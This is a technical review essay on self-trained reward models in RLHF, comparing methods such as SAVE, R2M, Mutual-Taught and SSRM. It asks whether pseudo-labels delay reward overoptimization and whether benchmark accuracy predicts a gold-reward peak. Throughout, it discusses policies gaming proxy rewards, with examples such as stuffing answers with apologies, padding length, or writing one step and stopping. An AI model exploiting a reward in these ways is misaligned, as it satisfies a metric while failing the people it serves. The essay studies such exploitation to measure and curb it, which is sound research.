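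Some of the extra length may be useful, since people often want a fuller answer. But simulated annotators that favor length in the training labels also favor it in the final evaluation, so a higher win rate could come from better answers or only from longer ones. Comparing RLP with PPO on answers of similar length would help separate the two explanations. Lang and colleagues give average lengths for the pseudo-labeled pairs but not for the answers the judges compared.

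### One win rate per policy

Even if RLP's advantage over PPO is real, it could have several explanations. The retrained reward model might raise win rates at every amount of optimization, or it might delay the peak. Training might also have stopped closer to the peak for the new policy, without the peak having moved. Lang and colleagues don't report the policies' KL or the number of PPO steps, and they don't plot results against either. These omissions matter because PPO in AlpacaFarm peaks within the first 80 of its 390 steps, so the choice of checkpoint can easily affect the result.

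The effect of the KL penalty also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. *AlpacaFarm* had to adjust for such differences, using a coefficient of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. RLP kept AlpacaFarm's default settings for the retrained reward model, so its policy and the original PPO policy may have ended up at different distances from the starting policy.

RLP's new samples also come from one policy, tuned against the original reward model. The reward model can learn from them about responses similar to that policy's, but not about those that a policy would find by optimizing harder.

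Researchers can plot the missing curve using smaller models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tuned a 410-million-parameter policy on AlpacaFarm's instructions and scored its outputs with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds and plotted the mean and spread of gold reward against KL. They trained their reward models on fresh gold labels in each round, so the experiment doesn't test self-training, but the same measurements would work for RLP.

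## Reward models updated on their own labels while the policy trains

RLP retrains its reward model only once, and the next policy can drift again. An obvious remedy is to keep retraining the reward model as the policy changes. SAVE (Wang, Wu and colleagues) updates both the policy and the reward model at every training step. So does R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) alternates between the two models in longer rounds.

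| | Response labeled as better | What the update changes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVE | Any that scores above the prompt's predicted average | The whole reward model | Every policy step |
| R2M | The highest-scoring one in a group | An added attention module and the scoring layer | Every policy step |
| Mutual-Taught | The one from the newer policy | The whole reward model, restarted from its original weights | After a round of policy training |

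*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) also repeats the labeling and retraining, but every round ends before PPO begins, so the labels can't adapt as PPO changes the policy.

### SAVE's split around the average

SAVE's anchor, the predicted average score for a prompt, comes from a second output layer called the value head. Wang, Wu and colleagues started from an open 3-billion-parameter reward model that had already learned from preference pairs. They froze it while the value head learned to predict the mean score of 16 policy responses per prompt. Each of the 320 training steps then went as follows:

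1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 32 prompts.
2. The reward model scores them, subtracts the anchor, and drops the responses closest to it.
3. The reward model trains on the rest, treating those above the anchor as good and those below as bad. It skips prompts with responses on only one side. The value head then learns the new average scores.
4. The updated reward model rescores the same responses, and the policy trains on those rewards.

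At the start, a response counts only if it is at least 1.1 points from the anchor. This margin shrinks to zero by the midpoint of training, after which near ties count too. The researchers set the reward model's learning rate at a twentieth of the policy's, because larger updates might amplify errors in the labels.

The loss has a side effect that could bear on overoptimization. If n responses land above the anchor V, with scores r₁ to rₙ, their part of the loss is

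log(e^V + e^(r₁) + … + e^(rₙ)) − (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n

This loss falls when all the scores rise relative to V, and also when they move closer together. With an anchor at 0 and good responses scoring 1, 1 and 3, a training step pushes the 3 down and the two 1s up. If the reward model overrates the response that scored 3, the policy now gains less by imitating it. This could help even if the reward model ranks the three responses wrongly, though it also shrinks the gap when a response deserves its higher score. Evening out the scores doesn't by itself change their order, so any delay in overoptimization from this effect would show up under reinforcement learning and not under best-of-N.

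Wang, Wu and colleagues tested the reward models on six public sets of response pairs. They trained the policies, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with other responses to the same prompt.

| Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on existing preference pairs | 76.4 | 76.4 |
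| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| Full SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| Highest-scoring response against lowest | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Group's own mean as the anchor | 69.0 | 68.6 |

Updating the reward model as the policy changed, rather than with the policy frozen, raised average accuracy by 0.3 points with one policy and 0.8 with the other. Most of the 0.8 comes from one benchmark, JudgeBench, where accuracy was 68.3 with the policy frozen and 71.4 with it changing. The published scores are consistent with a test set of about 350 pairs, so the difference would be about 11 pairs. On the other five benchmarks, the average gain was 0.3 points. When the researchers replaced GRPO with another algorithm, GSPO, full SAVE with Qwen3-4B averaged 76.5, no better than with a frozen policy.

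The improvement over the original reward model looks small but more dependable. With Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers tried eight other combinations of learning rate, group size and filter, and all averaged between 76.4 and 76.6.

Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest, much as West-of-N does, left accuracy almost unchanged. Splitting each group of responses at its mean score lowered accuracy by about seven points, possibly because some responses always score above the mean and some below, so the reward model trains on every prompt, even when all 16 responses are about equally good.

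The paper's training curves show accuracy on two of the benchmarks but no independent score for the policy's outputs. The highest-against-lowest version levels off after about 200 steps, while SAVE keeps improving.

Independent judgments are available only for the end of training, when GPT-4.1 mini judged the policies on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 compares a policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, here GPT-5.2, and corrects the win rate for answer length. Arena-Hard uses harder requests.

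| Qwen3-4B policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.01% | 31.9% |
| Trained with the original reward model | 51.68% | 30.2% |
| Trained alongside SAVE's reward model | 53.28% | 33.5% |
| New policy, trained with SAVE's finished reward model | 54.24% | 33.9% |

Training with the original reward model lowered the Arena-Hard win rate by 1.7 points, which could be due to overoptimization or chance. SAVE's best results were 54.24% on AlpacaEval and 33.9% on Arena-Hard, 2.6 and 3.7 points higher than with the original reward model. The difference between two win rates on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so the AlpacaEval gain is about one standard error.

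Both of these best results came from a new policy trained against a reward model that no longer changed. The policy trained while the reward model was still changing did slightly worse on both benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-3B, the order on AlpacaEval 2 was the same, at 20.20% for the new policy, 17.85% for the policy trained alongside the reward model, and 16.31% with the original reward model. So most of SAVE's benefit may come from the finished reward model, and little or none from updating it during the policy's own training.

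### R2M and the policy's hidden states

R2M gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as a second source of information about each response. Hidden states are the internal numbers a language model computes as it processes text. A small attention module combines them with the reward model's own representation. The weight on the hidden states starts at zero and rises to 30% or 40% over training.

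R2M also trains on pseudo-labels. After each policy update, it takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in a group of eight (four for summaries) and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. The reward model then trains on that pair with the Bradley–Terry loss. Only the attention module and the scoring layer change.

R2M adds a second loss to spread out the reward model's scores. Late in training, the policy's responses become similar and so do their rewards, which leaves the policy little to learn from. The loss standardizes the scores in each group of responses, turns them into probabilities, and penalizes their entropy. Stretching all the scores equally doesn't change the standardized values, so the loss falls when one response stands out from the rest of its group. SAVE's loss, by contrast, pulls high scores together.

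Huang and colleagues argue that the entropy loss amplifies only real differences in quality, because random errors in the rewards cancel out on average. But a consistent bias doesn't cancel out, as in their example of overoptimization, where a reward model has learned to give high scores to apologies and the policy fills its answers with them. R2M's rule would label the top-scoring apology as preferred, and the entropy loss could then raise its score further above the others.

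The following results are for policies trained with GRPO. The first two columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the third shows how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summary of a Reddit post to the original summary.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3-8B | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 22.7% | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| More training on existing labeled pairs | 22.9% | 31.5% | 66.3% |
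| Self-labels without hidden states | 23.5% | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| Full R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% | 81.0% |

The version without hidden states is the closest to plain self-training. It raised the AlpacaEval win rates by 0.8 and 2.5 points, at most about one standard error, but did eight points worse than the fixed reward model on summaries. More training on labeled pairs lowered the summary result by about as much, so the self-labels may not have caused the drop.

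Full R2M did considerably better. With Llama-3-8B it gained 6.1 points, about 2.6 standard errors, and its answers were shorter than with the fixed reward model, so length doesn't explain the gain. The hidden states seem essential. In an ablation with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the win rate was 28.4% with a fixed reward model and 34.5% with R2M, but only 25.4% when random noise replaced the hidden states. Without the best-against-worst loss, R2M still reached 31.5%, so about half the gain didn't depend on the pseudo-labeled pairs, although the entropy loss also uses the reward model's own scores.

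R2M is a poor test of self-training because the hidden states it uses come from another pretrained language model and may contain knowledge that the reward model lacks. They may also explain the rise in accuracy on 1,024 UltraFeedback test pairs, from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy.

Huang and colleagues plot reward and KL during training and find that R2M moves the policy further and earns higher rewards. Since R2M also has higher final win rates, they conclude that it allows larger updates without triggering overoptimization. But the rewards in these plots come from the reward model being trained, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the entropy loss makes it give higher scores. Gao and colleagues found that, even with a fixed proxy, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward reached at a given KL without measurably improving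 gold reward.

They also sorted responses by hand into those that exploited the reward model and normal ones, and compared the policy's hidden states. Average similarity was 0.67 among the exploiting responses, 0.75 among the normal ones, and 0.45 between the two kinds. A reward model with access to hidden states could therefore learn to distinguish the two kinds, but would still need a correct label to identify which kind people prefer.

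The theoretical argument for R2M compares upper bounds on the reward model's error with and without R2M. Each bound has a term for imperfect representations, which R2M can reduce, and a term for the policy's drift, which is the same in both. The theorem therefore doesn't show that R2M reduces the error that grows as the policy drifts. A smaller upper bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

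### Mutual-Taught and the newer response

Mutual-Taught labels the updated policy's response as preferred over the earlier policy's. The policy first writes five responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The old and new policies then answer another set of prompts, and the reward model trains on these labeled pairs, together with pairs that it scored for the first policy update.

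Shi and colleagues justify the labels by noting that the new policy has just been optimized against the reward model. Its responses are therefore likely to score higher than the older policy's, but they are better on average only until the gold reward peaks. After that, the reward model learns to prefer responses that are worse on average.

Mutual-Taught has several safeguards that limit the damage. It keeps the saved version of the new policy that most often beats the old policy, and stops if that version wins less than 60% of the time. It also discards a pair if the old policy's response scores higher by more than one standard deviation. Pairs with a smaller disagreement stay in, so Mutual-Taught can train the reward model against its own ranking, which SAVE and R2M never do directly. But all the safeguards depend on the reward model's scores, so they won't catch a response that the model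 confidently overrates.

The main experiment used Llama-3-8B as the policy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. It updated the policy twice and the reward model once in between. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after the first policy update and 54.1% after the second, and the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 20.6% to 38.4%. Repeated DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 34.7% on Arena-Hard after three updates.

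The updated reward model can't explain the whole difference. After one policy update, when both methods had used only the original reward model, Mutual-Taught already led repeated DPO by 4.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 (38.4% to 33.6%). Its final lead was 6.9 points. The researchers lowered the learning rate for repeated DPO, which may account for some of the early gap. Choosing among saved policies may also have helped Mutual-Taught.

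A separate experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward model. Shi and colleagues trained a different policy, Mistral-7B, with one round of DPO against each version of the reward model. The policy won 42.0% of its comparisons when trained with the original reward model, 45.5% with the first update and 46.8% with the second. The total gain of 4.8 percentage points is just under two standard errors.

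They also had the reward models choose among responses that the twice-updated policy wrote to 2,000 prompts, and asked GPT-4 to compare the choices. The second update's choice won 67.3% of the comparisons, lost 12.2% and tied the rest. This is the strongest evidence in the three papers that retraining improves a reward model on the responses a tuned policy writes. However, the second policy's AlpacaEval answers were 12% longer than the first's, so the reward model may have learned to prefer longer answers, and GPT-4 may have favored them too.

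On RewardBench, a general accuracy test, the average rose from 84.7 to 87.0. The reasoning category improved by 9.3 points, enough to account for the entire gain.

Two ablations suggest why the method works. When the reward model trained only on its own rankings of the first policy's responses, the final AlpacaEval win rate fell by 6.3 points, almost to the level of repeated DPO with a fixed reward model. But when the researchers kept the pairs of old and new responses and let the reward model label them by score, the win rate fell by less than a point. The benefit seems to come mostly from including the new policy's responses, and little from assuming they are better. This supports the original case for self-training on policy samples, although single runs can easily differ by a few points.

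Answers to math problems can be checked without relying on a judge's taste. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy fell from 75.2% before training to 70.7% with Mutual-Taught and 69.7% with repeated DPO. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to training prompts that contain little mathematics.

### Finding a peak when the proxy changes

Proxy rewards at steps 100 and 200 are on the same scale if the reward model is fixed, but may not be if it changes between them. If the average proxy reward rises from 2 to 3, the policy may have improved under the reward model, or the reward model may have added 1 to every score. Such a shift doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss or R2M's entropy loss, and it doesn't change SAVE's loss if the anchor rises with the scores. Widening margins can also raise the scores of good responses without changing the ranking.

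Rescoring every saved policy with one version of the reward model puts the results on a single scale, but neither the original nor the final version is neutral. The policy may already have learned to exploit the original, and the final version has trained on the policy's outputs using labels it made itself. Determining whether quality has peaked therefore requires a fixed evaluator from outside the training loop.

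Shi and colleagues supply an example. In an additional experiment, they divided the prompts for policy training into four parts and ran four rounds.

| Round | Wins over the previous policy, by the reward model | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

In the fourth round, the reward model still preferred the new policy's responses more than half the time, but the win rate judged by GPT-4 fell by 4.6 points, or nearly two standard errors. The 60% rule ended the run there and kept the third policy. Without the rule, the next update would have trained the reward model to prefer the fourth policy's responses to the third's.

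This decline doesn't show whether updating the reward model delays a peak. Repeated DPO with a fixed reward model also got worse in its last round until the researchers lowered the learning rate. But the two experiments divided the prompts differently, and the paper reports no KL for either. It's also unclear whether the reward model changed between these four rounds. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that overoptimization may occur if the rounds continue without limit.

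Wolf and colleagues avoided the problem of a changing proxy by using the same gold model in every round. The same procedure would work for SAVE or R2M, with a fixed reward model as the control. Applying it to Mutual-Taught would require measuring KL from the original policy, because each round of DPO uses the previous policy as its reference.

A simpler option is to freeze the finished reward model and compare it with the original in an ordinary gold-reward experiment. Wang, Wu and colleagues already trained new policies against SAVE's finished reward model, so the remaining work would be to save those policies at intervals and score their responses with a gold model. This would test whether gold reward peaks later with the finished reward model than with the original, but not whether updating the reward model during training protects the policy.

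A non-exhaustive search found no study that plots gold reward against KL for a self-trained reward model. The closest result comes from *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that score each step of a solution. Policies trained with an unsupervised version began to exploit the reward substantially later than those trained with a supervised version, and stayed closer to the starting policy. The unsupervised policies could therefore have moved more slowly and begun exploiting the reward at the same KL. One policy eventually learned to write a single reasoning step and stop.

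The researchers then trained another reward model by the supervised method, but with labels from the unsupervised model instead of ground-truth labels. The most trivial form of exploitation disappeared, so they concluded that the labels mattered more than the training procedure. Labels from a model can evidently make a reward model harder to exploit in some ways than ground-truth labels do. But the experiment compares two sources of labels, and doesn't test a reward model before and after training on its own labels.

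## Whether higher accuracy on held-out pairs means a later gold peak

SAVE's gain of about one point on public benchmarks is a typical kind of result for self-trained reward models. Held-out accuracy is easy to measure because it requires only a fixed set of labeled pairs, without tuning a policy or running a gold model. If higher accuracy reliably went with a later gold peak, the accuracy results could replace the missing gold-reward curves.

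### SSRM's accuracy gains

Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling (SSRM), the method of He and colleagues, produced much larger gains. They pooled eight public preference datasets, about 700,000 pairs, and hid most of the labels. They trained Gemma-2B on a quarter of the labels and Llama-3-8B on one-sixteenth. Each reward model then predicted the hidden labels, and they kept the predictions with at least 80% confidence. They trained the model on those pairs and the labeled ones, and ran this procedure for three rounds. A third model, PairRM, was already a reward model, so they trained it only on its own predictions for a separate collection of pairs.

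| Accuracy on RewardBench | PairRM (0.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 58.0% | 52.4% | 68.8% |
| After one round | 68.7% | 55.3% | 79.0% |
| After three rounds | 70.1% | 62.5% | 84.2% |
| With all the human labels | – | 65.8% | 86.2% |

RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs, so gains of 10 to 15 points are far larger than sampling error. Self-training closed about three-quarters of the accuracy gap between training on partial and full labels for Gemma, and almost nine-tenths for Llama. Some of the improvement may come from longer training, since every round repeats the labeled pairs and the main results include no run that only repeats them.

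A policy could also exploit a weakness that the averages don't show. Gemma's accuracy rose from 91% to 94% with self-training on the ordinary chat pairs, which favor longer answers, but was 36% before and after on the hard chat pairs, which favor simpler ones. This reward model probably favored long answers from the start, and training on its own labels did not correct that.

He and colleagues also found that Gemma was underconfident at first and that its confidence matched its accuracy better after three rounds. Greater confidence alone wouldn't change what best-of-N picks, but accuracy also rose, so the ranking must have changed too, at least on pairs like those in the benchmark.

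The unlabeled pairs in SSRM came from existing datasets, not from a policy being tuned. SSRM therefore tests whether pseudo-labels can replace human labels on familiar data, but not whether they keep a reward model reliable as a policy drifts.

Only one experiment tuned a policy. The Gemma reward models from before and after self-training each labeled the same set of pairs, and the researchers used each set of labels for one round of DPO on a Gemma-2B policy. GPT-4 scored the answers on MT-Bench from 1 to 10. The policy scored 1.41 before tuning, 1.76 with labels from the original reward model and 2.29 with labels from the self-trained one. Self-training evidently improved the labels. But DPO on fixed pairs doesn't involve searching for responses that the reward model overrates, so we can't tell from this experiment where overoptimization begins.

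### Generative reward models that label their own data

A generative reward model writes a critique of two responses and then names the better one. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) self-trained such models on pairs from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. The model judges each pair eight times. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the pair's earlier pseudo-labels, and the response favored by the sum becomes the new pseudo-label. Reinforcement learning then rewards verdicts that match the pseudo-label, with a small bonus for critiques that resemble the others.

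Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 68.6% to 71.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 70.9% to 73.5% for Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning on the human labels reached only 69.8% and 72.5%. Without the memory of earlier pseudo-labels, the 8-billion-parameter model ended at 70.4%, slightly below its starting accuracy.

Half of the smaller model's total gain came from JudgeBench, which counts a verdict as correct only if the model picks the right response in both orders. Self-training can make a model's verdicts depend less on the order of the responses without teaching it anything new about what people prefer.

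The accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose from 80% to 91.5% over 320 training steps. Liang and colleagues still used human labels to drop the pairs that the model already judged correctly all eight times. They report no results for best-of-N or for a tuned policy. The 1 to 16 samples in one of their plots are repeated verdicts on the same pair, not responses to choose from.

*GRAM-R²* comes closer to a gold-reward experiment. It first trained reward models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on a million labeled pairs, for which a helper model had written explanations. The reward models then labeled 1.5 million more pairs in three batches, keeping only confident majority verdicts, and trained again after each batch. The helper model also explained these new labels.

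The 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.7% on RM-Bench and 81.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 79.2% and 76.9% for a standard generative reward model trained on the same labeled pairs. The standard model lacked both the explanations and the pseudo-labels, so these gains can't be credited to self-training alone. Accuracy generally rose with more data, but most of the improvement came from the million labeled pairs and the first half-million unlabeled ones.

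The researchers also ran best-of-N with up to about 30 responses per question. The questions came from a benchmark in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to predict how well a reward model will work in tuning. Because the questions have known answers, correctness served as an independent reward. On programming problems, the answers picked by one public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, got markedly worse as N grew, while those picked by GRAM-R² did not.

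This does plot independent reward over N, but it is weak evidence on whether self-training moved a peak. An N of 30 is only about 2.4 nats, and the plot has no curve for the same reward model before it trained on pseudo-labels. The unlabeled data came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, not from policy samples. An extended version of *GRAM-R²* reports that PPO with this reward model also beat PPO with the others on AlpacaEval 2, which supports the finished model as a whole.

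More recent work still relies on accuracy. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used pseudo-labels to fit reward models to individual users, and its main results are again shares of test pairs ranked correctly. For new users of Chatbot Arena, its accuracy was 81.0%, against 78.4% for the next-best method.

### One overrated response in a thousand

A bad response that the policy writes once in a thousand attempts, like the one in the West-of-N example, barely affects accuracy even if the reward model scores it above all the rest. If RewardBench's 2,985 pairs came from this policy, about six would include it, and accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 points. But best-of-N picks it more often as N grows.

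To see the effect on gold reward, suppose the bad response has a gold reward of −2 and the gold rewards of all the other responses follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first reward model in the table ranks everything except the bad response perfectly, so its accuracy is 99.8%. The second does not systematically overrate any one bad response, but random noise in its scores lowers its accuracy to 75%.

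| | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first model picks the bad response | 1.6% | 6% | 23% | 63% |
| Gold reward, first model (99.8% accurate) | 1.71 | 2.07 | 1.74 | −0.07 |
| Gold reward, second model (75% accurate) | 1.25 | 1.66 | 2.00 | 2.29 |

With the first reward model, gold reward peaks at an N of about 80 and has lost all its gains by 1,000, while with the second it never peaks. Correcting the first model's single mistake would add 0.2 points of accuracy and remove the downturn.

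Self-training could easily raise accuracy and also introduce a peak in gold reward. If it smoothed out enough noise to raise the second model's accuracy from 75% to 80%, but also taught the model to overrate one response in a thousand, accuracy would still be nearly five points higher, but gold reward would now rise and then fall. Conversely, in the second round of West-of-N, the chosen summaries improved even though held-out accuracy fell by a point.

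### Studies that tested the link directly

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) used a synthetic setting to compare the accuracy of reward models with the performance of the policies optimized against them. The correlation was positive but weak, and reward models with similar accuracy could lead to policies of different quality. In their conference slides, they add that such reward models can overoptimize quite differently. They suggest that this involves more than random noise in the scores, whereas the two models in the table above differ by such noise. They also found that, for a fixed budget, adding responses to each prompt improves an accuracy test more than adding prompts.

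The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says that current benchmarks for reward models do not accurately predict how well the policies trained with them will perform. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) likewise observes that progress in evaluating reward models hasn't brought matching progress in how useful they are.

A more detailed test comes from Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They used mathematics, where correctness settles which response is better. Two policies each wrote 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems, and 14 public reward models chose among them. The researchers fitted the best-of-N formula of Gao and colleagues to the proxy reward and to the true reward, and defined the degree of overoptimization as

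γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true-reward curve)

They computed γ once with correctness as the true reward and once with the scores of the best-performing reward model.

Reward models with a low γ did better at best-of-64 and under PPO. γ explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results (r² > 0.7). Part of the correlation with best-of-64 results is automatic, because γ is calculated from a curve that includes the best-of-64 result on the same problems.

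Kim and colleagues then built 16 accuracy tests and checked how well each predicted γ. The ranges in the table cover both policies and both versions of the true reward.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an unaligned GPT-4 | 0.01–0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.60–0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.80–0.94 |
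| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.84–0.94 |

The first row uses the design of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, and accuracy on it predicted almost nothing. The human solutions averaged only 219 tokens, while the unaligned GPT-4 tended to be wordy, so a reward model could pick the correct solution by preferring the shorter one. GPT-4o's step-by-step versions of the human solutions averaged 407 tokens, which made the two sides harder to tell apart by length.

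The tests with several wrong solutions also used a stricter rule, under which every correct solution had to outscore every wrong one. Averaging over the nine pairs in the third row instead lowered r² to between 0.63 and 0.85. The strict rule is closer to best-of-N, where one overrated response is enough to cause a bad choice. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* similarly reports that a benchmark comparing one correct solution with many wrong ones correlated strongly with the results of optimized policies, while RewardBench correlated only weakly.

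A well-built accuracy test can predict overoptimization, at least in mathematics. But even a test with nine wrong solutions would include a one-in-a-thousand response less than 1% of the time, so the high correlations must come from much more common errors.

A low γ is also not quite the same as a late peak. Suppose proxy reward rises in a straight line that starts with the same slope as gold reward. The definition then reduces to

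γ = k / (3d* − k)

where d* is the location of the gold peak and k is the largest d measured. In this case, a lower γ does mean a later peak. With k = 2.44, which corresponds to 1,024 samples, a peak at d* = 2 gives a γ of 0.68. But if random noise makes gold reward rise half as fast as proxy reward, without ever turning down, γ is 1. The reward model with no peak at all then looks worse than the one that peaks at 4 nats.

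Fourteen reward models are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. With that many, an r² of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.93. The accuracy test that best predicts γ may not best predict final performance. One test had an r² near 0.9 with γ but 0.74 with the PPO results, where another test exceeded 0.83.

These 14 reward models differ in size, training data and design, whereas a self-training experiment compares a reward model with a retrained copy of itself. A correlation across such different models may not hold for that narrower comparison. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives an example from methods such as DPO, in which the policy's own probabilities serve as an implicit reward. The accuracy of that reward had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and a related method, SLiC. A third method, IPO,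 showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models had higher accuracy and also gave better answers. Models of the same size showed no visible relationship.

### Accuracy and the speed of tuning

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also responds to the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the reward variance, which is how widely a reward model's scores vary over a policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

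(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy reward.

A second theorem uses a simplified policy with one adjustable number for each possible response. It shows that a policy trained against a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to improve in true reward than one trained against a reward model with an accuracy of at most 2/n, where n is the number of possible responses. For example, a reward model could score the best response far above the rest but rank every other pair wrongly. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy would be 0.2%, yet a policy tuned against it would learn to give the best response.

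These results concern training time, not KL. Pseudo-labels tend to widen the margins between scores, which also raises the reward variance, so a policy could do better after a fixed number of steps even if the gold peak hasn't moved. Razin and colleagues normalize the scores in their experiments, which removes the effect of widening all margins by the same factor, but some responses may still stand out more than before.

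They also prove that a reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so no single benchmark score can describe how well it will work for both. They point out that during tuning the reward model scores only the current policy's responses, so its accuracy on pairs from other models may be misleading.

### When accuracy is informative

Accuracy is informative when it improves because of more labels or a larger reward model. Coste and colleagues note that both changes reduced overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and both usually raise accuracy too. A developer who doubles the number of human labels and sees higher accuracy therefore has good reason to expect higher gold reward.

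Accuracy is also a good measure of random error. If gold rewards and noise are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and gold reward is sin(π(a − ½)), where a is the accuracy on random pairs. Best-of-N then achieves that fraction of the gold reward it would achieve with a perfect reward model. Raising accuracy from 70% to 75% increases the fraction from 0.59 to 0.71, so gold reward rises by a fifth at every N. Self-training may well deliver this worthwhile gain, but the gain raises the curve without delaying a peak.

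New human labels can also correct a reward model's consistent errors, such as scoring padded answers too highly. These corrections raise accuracy on random pairs, though the increase reflects only a little of the benefit. Pseudo-labels can raise accuracy on familiar pairs while leaving the reward model's worst errors in place or strengthening them.

SSRM's reward models would be a good test of this difference. The self-trained Llama model was only two points less accurate than the one trained on sixteen times as many human labels. If accuracy determines the gold peak, the two models should peak at nearly the same point and height. If the number of human labels limits the peak's height, as Aouad and colleagues' scaling law implies, the fully labeled model should peak higher. Running best-of-N with both models on the same large pools of responses and scoring the chosen responses with a gold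 model would show which prediction is right.

### Accuracy on the highest-scoring samples

An accuracy test for overoptimization has to use the responses that optimization selects. For best-of-N, a researcher could draw 1,000 policy samples per prompt, keep the ten that the reward model scores highest, and use the gold model to label all 45 pairs among them. In the example of the overrated response, 63% of these sets would contain it, and the reward model would misrank all nine pairs that include it. Average accuracy across all the sets would fall by about 12.6 points, compared with 0.2 points on random pairs.

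The original and the retrained reward model each need to be tested on pairs from their own ten highest-scored responses. If both were tested on the original's top ten, the retrained model could look better by correcting the original's mistakes there while making new ones on responses that the original had scored lower. Because the two sets of pairs may differ in difficulty, it would also help to compare the average gold reward of the response each model scores highest out of N, at two values of N. If the best of 1,000 has a lower average gold reward than the best of 100, the gold peak must come before N = 1,000.

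This takes as many responses as plotting the whole gold-reward curve, and Kim and colleagues needed more than 500,000 for a single reward model. But only ten responses per prompt need a gold judgment, so people could replace the gold model, though having them judge the whole pool would be far too expensive.

For reinforcement learning, the samples should come from policies tuned against each reward model and saved at several values of KL, because the starting policy might almost never produce the responses that matter most, even in 1,000 attempts.

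## What has moved the gold peak in comparable experiments

Self-training is one of several methods proposed to help reward models score unfamiliar responses. Researchers have tested some of the other methods by measuring gold reward as optimization increases. Their results provide a rough benchmark for self-training.

### Fresh gold labels

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated gold labeling, the expensive procedure that self-training would replace. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers then trained a new proxy, usually with 70 million parameters, and tuned a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps with almost no KL penalty. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions.

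In the first round, gold reward fell sharply beyond a KL of about 200 nats and dropped below zero. By the fourth round, it no longer collapsed within the range tested and stayed positive even at high KL, and the policy earned more gold reward for a given KL. Gains became small after the third round, and every version of the method still showed some overoptimization. The researchers plotted the curves but did not estimate where each one peaks, so the size of any delay is unknown.

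Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, however, the pooled set was four times as large as the first round's, and extra labels usually help wherever they come from. Training each proxy on only the latest 1,000 pairs is a fairer test of policy samples. These proxies had no more labels than the first-round proxy and still avoided the collapse, though this version used four random seeds instead of the usual eight.

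So it matters which responses the gold model judges, as well as how many. This supports one half of the case for self-training, that a reward model benefits from training on the policy's own samples. It doesn't show whether the reward model can label those samples itself.

The result is also consistent with the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived from the number of labels, because that limit applies only to pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards. From the second round on, this experiment draws its pairs from a policy already tuned on earlier labels, so the new labels go to responses that optimization reaches.

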